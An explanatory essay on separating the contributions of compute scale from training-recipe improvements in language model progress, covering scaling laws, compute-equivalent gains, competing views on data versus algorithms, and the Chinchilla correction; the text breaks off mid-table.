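# Separating the effects of scale from training recipe changes in language model progress

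## Scale, training recipe and what a fair comparison requires

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Within a few years, these models have become far better at writing software, answering examination questions and holding conversations. Over the same period, developers increased the scale of training by using much more computation, more data and larger networks. They also changed how they select text, design the network, set the training procedure and modify the model after training. It is hard to tell from the field's history how much of the improvement was caused by scale and how much by these changes in method, because developers have tended to introduce both together, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The answer matters for forecasting, because anyone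 who expects chips or money to run short needs to know how much past progress relied on them.

### How a language model learns

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web, and removing duplicates and unwanted material. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the network processes many passages and predicts the next token at each position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

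Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is awkward to use. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the better ones, as judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check.

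Loss is the quantity that pretraining reduces. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next: 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, 1.39 if one in four, and zero if the model was certain and right. The average over a long test text is the model's loss on that text, and lower is better. (Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

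Two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same test text with the same tokenizer. Some texts are harder to predict than others, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. If the models were trained on different text, even a shared test text can be unfair, because it may resemble one model's training text more than the other's. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, therefore scored such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what users care about, but they are noisier.

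### Counting compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For most purposes a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

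*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes a model with 7.75 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 155 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 7.75 billion × 155 billion, or 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would need 83 days for this training. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only that fraction.

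A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to these quantities. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Researchers estimate the five constants from many training runs. The estimates depend on how those runs were done and may differ with other data or another network design.

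### Where scale ends and the recipe begins

Scale means the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the compute they imply. The training recipe is everything else that shapes the trained model. It includes the quality and mix of the data, the architecture (the design of the network), the objective (what training rewards), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the schedule for changing the size of those adjustments. It also includes tuning (the search for good settings such as the learning rate, batch size and warmup length), post-training, and the division of a given compute budget between model size and training tokens.

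The optimizer is clearly part of the recipe, but data are harder to place. The number of tokens is scale and their quality is recipe, so a developer who filters a collection changes both. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens, so the 155-billion-token run above would need about 17 passes over it. The D in the formula counts tokens processed, including repeats, so 17 passes over OpenWebText and one pass over 155 billion fresh tokens are equal in scale. Any difference between the two models comes from the recipe.

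Longer training causes a similar confusion. If the developer keeps the 7.75 billion parameters and doubles the tokens to 310 billion, compute also doubles, so the improvement is a scale effect even though the model is no larger. If the developer instead halves the parameters and doubles the tokens, compute stays at 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and only the recipe has changed. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget is called compute-optimal. Many developers deliberately train smaller models on more tokens than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A comparison at equal parameter count can therefore hide a large difference in compute.

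Training text written by another model is the hardest case to compare fairly. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, and much synthetic training data has a similar origin. Suppose that the 7.75-billion-parameter model teaches a student of 1.82 billion parameters, also trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Training the student takes about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an eighteenth of what the teacher's training took. The usual practice is to count only the student's compute, as the research group Epoch AI notes, which makes a result that is partly due to the teacher's compute look like an improvement in method. It is not obvious how much of the teacher's compute to count toward each student, since one teacher can serve many. Busbridge and colleagues therefore treat the case where a teacher already exists separately from the case where the compute budget must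 also cover training one.

The European Commission takes the stricter view and expects developers to include synthetic data generation when they estimate a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the estimate for a distilled model must also include the original model's compute. In research papers, a gain from a teacher model normally counts as a recipe gain, and readers have to ask how much compute the teacher required.

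### Measuring a recipe in units of compute

A recipe change that raises a benchmark score from 50 to 60 can't be compared directly with one that lowers loss by 0.1. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train one model with each recipe using the same compute, C, then find C′, the compute the old recipe would need to match the new recipe's result. The gain is C′/C. Both recipes must be tuned as well as possible for each compute budget, or the ratio will partly reflect poor tuning.

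Suppose the old recipe scores 50 with 10²¹ FLOP, the new recipe scores 60 with the same amount, and the old one needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 60. The new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is then 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, measured against the old recipe. If the developer then uses four times as much training compute, and the gain is still 5 at that scale, effective compute reaches 2 × 10²² FLOP. This is 20 times the old model's 10²¹ FLOP, with a factor of 4 from scale and a factor of 5 from the recipe. Because the factors multiply, analysts usually calculate their shares using logarithms, which attributes 46% of the increase to scale and 54% to the recipe.

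Software progress is the year-to-year fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Much of the literature calls it algorithmic progress, although better data also contribute to it.

The unit is convenient but easy to misuse. A technique with a gain of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark may not make a model as useful overall as five times the pretraining compute would, because extra compute tends to help on many tasks and the technique may help on only a few. The gain also depends on the performance level used for the comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, observe that an easy target makes recipe improvements look small, since the old method can reach it with a little more compute. If the old method can't reach a harder target with any amount of compute, the gain has no finite value. Separate gains of 2 and 3 combine to give 6 only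 if neither change alters the effect of the other.

### Why the credit has no unique division

The same difficulty arises between scale and recipe themselves. Take four models, made by training an old and a new recipe at a small and a large scale, with these invented test scores:

| | Small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 55 |
| New recipe | 50 | 75 |

The score rises by 35 points from the old small model to the new large one. If we count scale first, moving along the top row, we attribute 15 points to scale and the other 20 to the recipe. If we count the recipe first, moving down the left column, we attribute 10 points to the recipe and the other 25 to scale. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because 10 of the 35 points appear only when the two changes occur together, and we attribute all 10 to whichever change we count second.

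Averaging the two orders gives scale 20 points and the recipe 15. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. With three factors there are six possible orders, and Erdil and Besiroglu average over all six to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. The shares add up to the total, and no factor gains from being counted earlier or later. But the rule is only a convention for splitting the joint points, and the average is the wrong number for many practical purposes. The relevant gain from scale is 25 points for a developer who already has the new recipe and is considering a larger run, and 15 for a historian who asks what bigger budgets alone would have achieved.

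In compute-equivalent terms, the joint points look like a gain that grows with scale. Suppose the large runs use ten times the compute of the small ones, and the old recipe's score keeps rising by 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute. To match the new recipe, the old one then needs about 4.6 times the compute at the small scale and about 21.5 times at the large scale. Such a gain is called scale-dependent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, with the familiar single multiplier as its value at one point.

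This comparison requires all four models, but the public record usually contains only the old small one and the new large one. The old recipe at large scale is the most likely to be missing, because few developers who can afford a large run will spend the money on an outdated recipe. An observer who sees only the scores of 40 and 75 and attributes the whole difference to scale overestimates its effect by at least 10 points.

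### Three kinds of evidence

In a controlled ablation, a researcher trains the missing models, changing or removing one ingredient and holding the rest fixed, including compute. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, take a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with 3.6 million parameters and swap one component at a time. They try several learning rates for each version and record how much compute it needs to reach the same loss. Patel and Han train every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections, with equal compute and the same tokenizer, which expands the four-cell table to 49 cells.

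Ablations support causal claims more directly than any other kind of evidence, but only at the scale tested. Patel and Han's largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about 1/720 of the 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in the example above. The effects measured in separate ablations may also not sum to the combined effect, because developers fit components to one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Holding everything else fixed can also be unfair, because a learning rate that suits the old optimizer can put the new one at a disadvantage.

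In a scaling study, the researcher instead keeps one recipe, varies the scale and fits a curve. Some runs keep the model and vary the number of tokens, while others keep total compute fixed and vary the model's size against the number of tokens to find the best split. Comparing the curves for two recipes gives the compute-equivalent gain at every budget in the range and shows whether it grows. Beyond that range the curve is an extrapolation, and a small error in its slope becomes a large error in compute after several powers of ten. Keeping a recipe can mean using the same learning rate at every model size or searching for the best rate at each size, and either choice can bend the curve. The best rate changes with model size, so the first option puts some models at a disadvantage, while the second requires many more runs.

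Neither method works for the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot retrain them and their recipes are mostly secret. Analysts instead use regressions, fitting a formula to the scores, sizes, training data and publication dates of many released models. Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law given earlier and multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date. These factors capture any improvement over the years that doesn't show up in the parameter or token counts. That includes both better data and better use of data, which the method cannot separate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) adds separate terms for the company and for the individual model.

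The great advantage of a regression is that it covers the models people actually use, at their real size. Its weakness is that the analyst controls for differences between models only statistically, not by experiment. Where scale and recipe improved together, many ways of dividing the credit between them fit the data almost equally well. The data can also be too sparse for finer questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few suitable models, across too narrow a range of compute, to examine whether gains depend on scale.

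Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a further problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Laboratories choose how much to spend after seeing how good their methods are in smaller experiments. If those with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated effect of data includes part of the gain from better methods, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If a laboratory with a better method instead stops at a smaller run because that is enough to win, the estimate is too high. Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher sets how much compute each recipe gets, independently of the laboratory's prospects. As an alternative, Whitfill suggests looking for an outside event that changed a laboratory's compute but not its methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify, if the laboratory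 did not use the wait to improve its recipe.

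## Three views of what has driven language model progress

Few researchers doubt that a model trained today outperforms an older one trained with the same compute, or that better data and better algorithms both help explain why. Researchers disagree about how much scale, data and algorithms have each contributed, as the discussion under Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) shows. Some hold that scale has driven nearly all the progress of the best models. Others hold that the recipe, and above all the data, produced much of the progress that people credit to compute or clever algorithms. A third group thinks the credit can't be divided into fixed shares, because scale and recipe each make the other more valuable.

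### Scale drives the frontier

The best-known argument for scale is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern that recurs through seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge even becomes a hindrance. Eventually someone succeeds with the opposite approach, a general method that uses far more computation to search or learn. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting exponentially cheaper while most researchers work as though the amount available to them were constant.

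In 1997, a computer using massive search on special hardware beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

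These contests were between different methods, though. The winners used more computation and had a different design that could benefit from it. Search and learning are recipe choices, so this history is a good reason to prefer methods that improve with compute, but we can't use it to determine how much of any particular improvement came from compute alone.

The researchers who first fitted scaling laws to language models claimed, more precisely, that all else equal, more training gives smoothly better results across a range of cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, who did some of that work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, restates the claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

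"All else equal" limits the claim to a fixed recipe. Concluding that scale drove actual progress also requires showing that compute grew much more than recipes improved. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports this premise for the frontier (the best models of the day), where it attributes 80–90% of performance to compute. The paper infers that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to chips, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast. In *3 Questions* (2026), its own summary of the research, the MIT FutureTech group adds that techniques matter considerably more away from the frontier.

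A less formal argument starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with a detailed account of its training. In *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, an online discussion from that year, one participant noted that Meta used a plain dense transformer and the most obvious forms of fine-tuning, yet the model ranked among the best in the world. Another participant put its training compute at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a rumoured 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 10²⁶ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If OpenAI or Google had a secret recipe ten times as efficient as Meta's, their models should have been far ahead with this much compute. Their models were not far ahead, so probably neither company had such a recipe.

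Other participants were less sure. Meta had disclosed less about its data cleaning than about its network, and companies that trained models later could use research published after GPT-4. Meta's recipe also differed significantly from older ones in the amount of training data relative to model size. GPT-3, from 2020, had learned from about an eighth of the tokens that later research recommends for a model of its size.

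Even if all the laboratories' recipes were equally good in 2024, they could all have improved greatly since 2020. Parity between competitors is therefore evidence about whether any laboratory has a secret advantage, but only weak evidence about what has driven progress over time. Stronger evidence would require a training run with GPT-3's recipe at Llama's scale, and the public record contains no such run.

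Parity may not last, either. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the start-up Magic announced a private recipe more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models, whose parameters anyone can download. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used the same recipe with ten times more compute.

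### Better data, credited to compute and algorithms

Forecasters often divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", a name for whatever compute doesn't explain. In August 2025 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge objected that this remainder is mostly better data, which should have its own term. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows of for this position.

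Millidge begins by noting that the core design of language models has changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on much more mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, much of it synthetic and similar in form to the tests developers care about. Alibaba also used more data, so scale accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

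Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on text of GPT-3's quality would have been much worse than GPT-4. On this account, such a model was never worth building and no laboratory released one, so observers overlook the role of data and attribute the whole difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to size.

Spending on data is consistent with this. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Companies evidently expect large returns from data, but they spend even more on compute, so spending alone doesn't show which contributes more. Millidge suggested training old and new recipes on both old and new data with equal compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small-scale experiment of this kind, found that the larger gains came from data.

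Dwarkesh Patel, who worked on that experiment, had already argued for data on other grounds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He argues that developers have instead widened the range of examples by hiring hundreds of experts for each skill to write solutions and marking schemes. He counts reinforcement learning as part of the same effort, since the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task and then learns from the good ones. Such data take a lot of compute to produce, however, so they are harder to treat as an alternative to scale.

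Patel also cites competition between companies as evidence that data is the main driver of progress. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI. Followers can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers through its public interface and training on them, but they can't copy training tricks, unpublished settings or small refinements of architecture this way. If such tricks were responsible for most progress, followers should be further behind than they are.

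The step about tricks is the doubtful one. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how rival laboratories identify the key advances after a breakthrough, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, seven months after its release.

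Distillation helps followers. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the smaller models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on difficult science questions, and orders of magnitude less in mathematics. Across a broad range of abilities, though, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Followers can also buy data. According to Interconnects, leading US laboratories pay enormous sums for new reinforcement learning environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at much lower prices. These purchases weaken the case that distillation explains followers' progress, but data could still explain it.

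A larger difficulty is that followers may catch up in a different way from how the leader got ahead. A teacher model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its size and training compute. Someone can therefore believe that scale drives the frontier and still accept that data explain how followers catch up.

### Why there may be no fixed shares

One argument against any fixed division of credit between scale and recipe changes is that the value of some recipe changes depends on compute. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with compute. The credit due to the transformer would then depend on the size of the models being compared.

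Other recipe changes mainly make more compute usable. As networks, training runs and clusters of chips grow, memory runs out and the adjustments to the parameters can explode or shrink to nothing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that much research on model design has been about overcoming these limits. A technique that keeps a huge run stable may have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in a small run that would have been stable without it, but the technique's gain has no finite value at a scale where the old recipe fails.

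Larger training budgets and better recipes also lead to each other. Better recipes lead companies to spend more on training because more capable models are so valuable to them. Amodei writes that the savings go entirely into smarter models. Larger budgets also help companies find better recipes, since the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and test, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. So one can't assume that recipes would have improved as quickly with small budgets, or that budgets would have grown as quickly without better recipes.

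Ho takes a similar position in Epoch AI's essay. His best guess is that software progress makes training about ten times more efficient each year, which would be a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that, so he attributes much of it to better data and to gains that grow with scale, though he isn't confident in either explanation. Models also improved in the year before he wrote the essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

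### Compute multipliers and the risk of double counting

Amodei describes the interaction in terms of "compute multipliers", in effect compute-equivalent gains expressed as savings in training cost. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and occasionally finds one of about 10. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the combined effect at 1.68 times a year, excluding hardware and running efficiency. He guessed that it was about 4 times a year in 2025.

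Amodei used this figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low training cost had startled investors, fit the trend. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, a developer could expect to match a year-old US model for about a quarter of its training cost. If DeepSeek-V3 was also weaker than that model, by enough to halve the cost again, then training it for one-eighth of the US model's cost would have been normal.

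At a constant 4 times a year, seven years of progress would come to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000 and can't find gains of that size in the history of transformer models. He sorts progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizer | Less than 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
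| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, but not quantified |
| Optimizations for a particular set-up | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but of unknown size |
| Changes that aren't about efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not expressed as a multiplier |

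Byrnes suspects that much of Amodei's figure comes from the optimizations, where it is easy to count a gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and the share of their capacity that it uses falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. When its engineers restore the share to 60%, they may record a multiplier of 1.5, which is accurate within the company. But an analyst who multiplies it by the doubling of chips gets a threefold gain, when the company is doing only twice as much computation as before.

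As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, these multiply to a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year. He chose the factors to fit the total and didn't test them separately. The comparison also covers only GPT-2's level of ability, so it would not reflect gains that appear only in much larger models.

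Readers challenged several of these estimates. Some listed newer techniques that the experiments behind the first row had not covered, and Byrnes raised his figure for the core algorithm from 3–5 to 10. One reader found that the published shares of chip capacity used in large training runs ranged only from 30% to 55% between 2019 and 2025, and argued that optimizations had therefore contributed about a factor of 2. Byrnes took the same figures as a sign that engineers must keep working just to hold the share steady as clusters grow. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a later study, also found that software gains outside the FLOP count were relatively minor. It estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed, somewhat above Byrnes's 1.3 and far below 4.

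Another reply was that Amodei had estimated the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes doubted that progress had sped up that much, since the easier discoveries should have come first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) provides some evidence against him. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes post-training and describes progress in matching existing capabilities, so it doesn't directly test Amodei's.

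One reader rejected the boundaries between the categories, arguing that better synthetic data come from better algorithms and that practice problems for reinforcement learning were of little use until someone invented the training method. The reader added that post-training also produces a measurable efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger base model. Byrnes answered that Amodei's description of compute multipliers didn't sound like it referred to post-training. The reader agreed, since Amodei discusses reinforcement learning separately, as a change in what developers scale, but still counted much of that change as algorithmic progress.

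DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, needed. In the same discussion, a reader offered this as evidence of a large compute multiplier without distillation or data aimed at the test. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's training collection contained about twenty times as much text from books, and that better tuning might also explain the gap. Without a run that held the data or the tuning fixed, neither side could show which had made the difference.

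Seven questions divide the three views:

- Did the developers of the models under comparison split their compute sensibly between parameters and training tokens?
- Did they tune the smaller or older model as carefully as the larger or newer one?
- At equal compute, how much of the improvement comes from data and how much from model design?
- Do recipe improvements become more valuable as compute grows?
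- Do some abilities appear only above a certain size, whatever the recipe?
- How much has post-training added, and how much compute did it take?
- Can statistics on released models separate causes that grew together?

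## Model size against training length: how the first scaling law was corrected

From 2020 to 2022, most developers of the largest language models divided their compute badly between parameters and training tokens because they relied on a scaling law that favoured very large models and short training. Other researchers then showed that smaller models trained for longer did better with the same compute, and eventually traced the mistake to how parameters were counted and small models were trained in the first experiments.

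### The case for very large models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. They also found that the model size with the lowest loss for a given compute budget C grew as C^0.73. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two exponents must add up to 1, and the number of tokens then grows only as C^0.27.

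Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between parameter updates. They had used the same batch size in most runs. Because large batches waste some compute, they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small ones. Before this adjustment the exponent was 0.88, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024).

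If a developer's compute grows 1,000 times, these exponents lead to very different models. With the first law's exponent of 0.73, the best model has about 155 times more parameters and needs only 6.5 times more tokens. With the later estimate of 0.5, parameters and tokens both grow about 32 times. The best model under the first law is nearly five times larger than under the second, and is trained on about a fifth of the text.

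Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted on this. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. Model size had tripled in two years, while the amount of training text had fallen slightly.

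Kaplan and colleagues found that their recommended split between model size and data would eventually leave models with too little training text. A model with too little text for its size overfits, meaning that it learns details of that text that don't help with new text. They estimated that avoiding this required data to grow as C^0.54, much faster than the C^0.27 in their recommended split. They calculated that the two trends would conflict at about 10¹² parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might reach their maximum performance there. DeepMind soon trained Gopher with more than half that compute, and the predicted limit turned out to come largely from the recommended split.

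### Deriving the best split

The best split follows from the loss formula introduced earlier, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ. For a fixed compute budget C, a model with N parameters can process D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this for D leaves a formula with N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B(6N/C)ᵝ

A larger model makes the second term smaller and the third term larger, because it leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel out. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

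αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

The left side is proportional to what the developer gains by making the model 1% larger, and the right side to what the developer loses by training it on 1% fewer tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)ᵃ and D = (C/6)ᵇ/G

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponent for model size therefore depends only on how quickly each term shrinks. If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. An exponent of 0.73 would require β to be about 2.7 times α. The data term would then shrink so much faster than the parameter term that most new compute could go into parameters.

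*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated the constants from 240 training runs as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. By these constants, the best model for Gopher's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Gopher has nearly four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter of the tokens.

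With the same constants, Gopher's size term is about 0.05 and its data term about 0.13, so most of its reducible loss came from training on too few tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has terms of about 0.08 each. Their sum is 0.16, down from Gopher's 0.18, even though the size term is larger.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The evidence for an exponent of 0.5 came from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training length in three ways. They first trained models of fixed sizes for several different lengths and noted which size reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50.

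For the second estimate, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too few tokens. The model sizes with the lowest loss gave an exponent of 0.49. For the third estimate, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs and obtained 0.46. They also repeated the second method on other data and obtained 0.50 for a different collection of web text and 0.53 for computer code.

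Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the two laws directly. For 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model has about 4.7 billion parameters under the first law and about 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained models close to both sizes with the same compute, batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is their best-controlled test of how to divide compute between model size and training length, though it involves just one pair of models.

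The better-known test was much larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on nearly five times as many tokens:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Compute, from 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
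| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. On some common-sense tests the difference was small or absent. Chinchilla also matched or beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they had in common, although Megatron-Turing NLG is more than seven times larger and took nearly 50% more compute to train.

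Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than the split between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training, modified the tokenizer and slightly altered the mix of text. In a test with 680-million-parameter models, the new optimizer and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss, so they probably contributed to Chinchilla's results. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, some of which may have overlapped with the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its lower loss than on benchmarks such as MMLU, where they thought overlap was less of a concern.

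Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal, but the 6ND formula puts Chinchilla's about 17% higher. According to the constants above, this extra compute would explain about a sixth of the predicted difference in loss, and the split between parameters and tokens would explain the rest. Nobody has divided the 7.6-point MMLU gain this way, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to longer training.

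Still, developers had credited model size with improvements that longer training could have supplied with less compute. The comparison shows that parameter count is a poor measure of what compute can achieve. It does not show that compute matters less, since both models used a great deal of it and both scaling laws predict that more would help. The division of a fixed compute budget between model size and training length is part of the recipe, so most of Chinchilla's advantage is a recipe gain, even though both are parts of scale and DeepMind obtained the gain by moving compute from one to the other. By the constants above, a well-divided run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

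### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. After a warmup period, developers usually lower it gradually until the end of the run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and had treated the loss at earlier points as the result of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the readings overstated the loss that a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached.

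This was a reasonable explanation, but nobody had shown that it accounted for the difference in exponents. Porian and colleagues tested it by reproducing the first law and correcting one feature at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text:

| Set-up, with corrections added in turn | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
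|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the first law | 0.86 | 0.84 |
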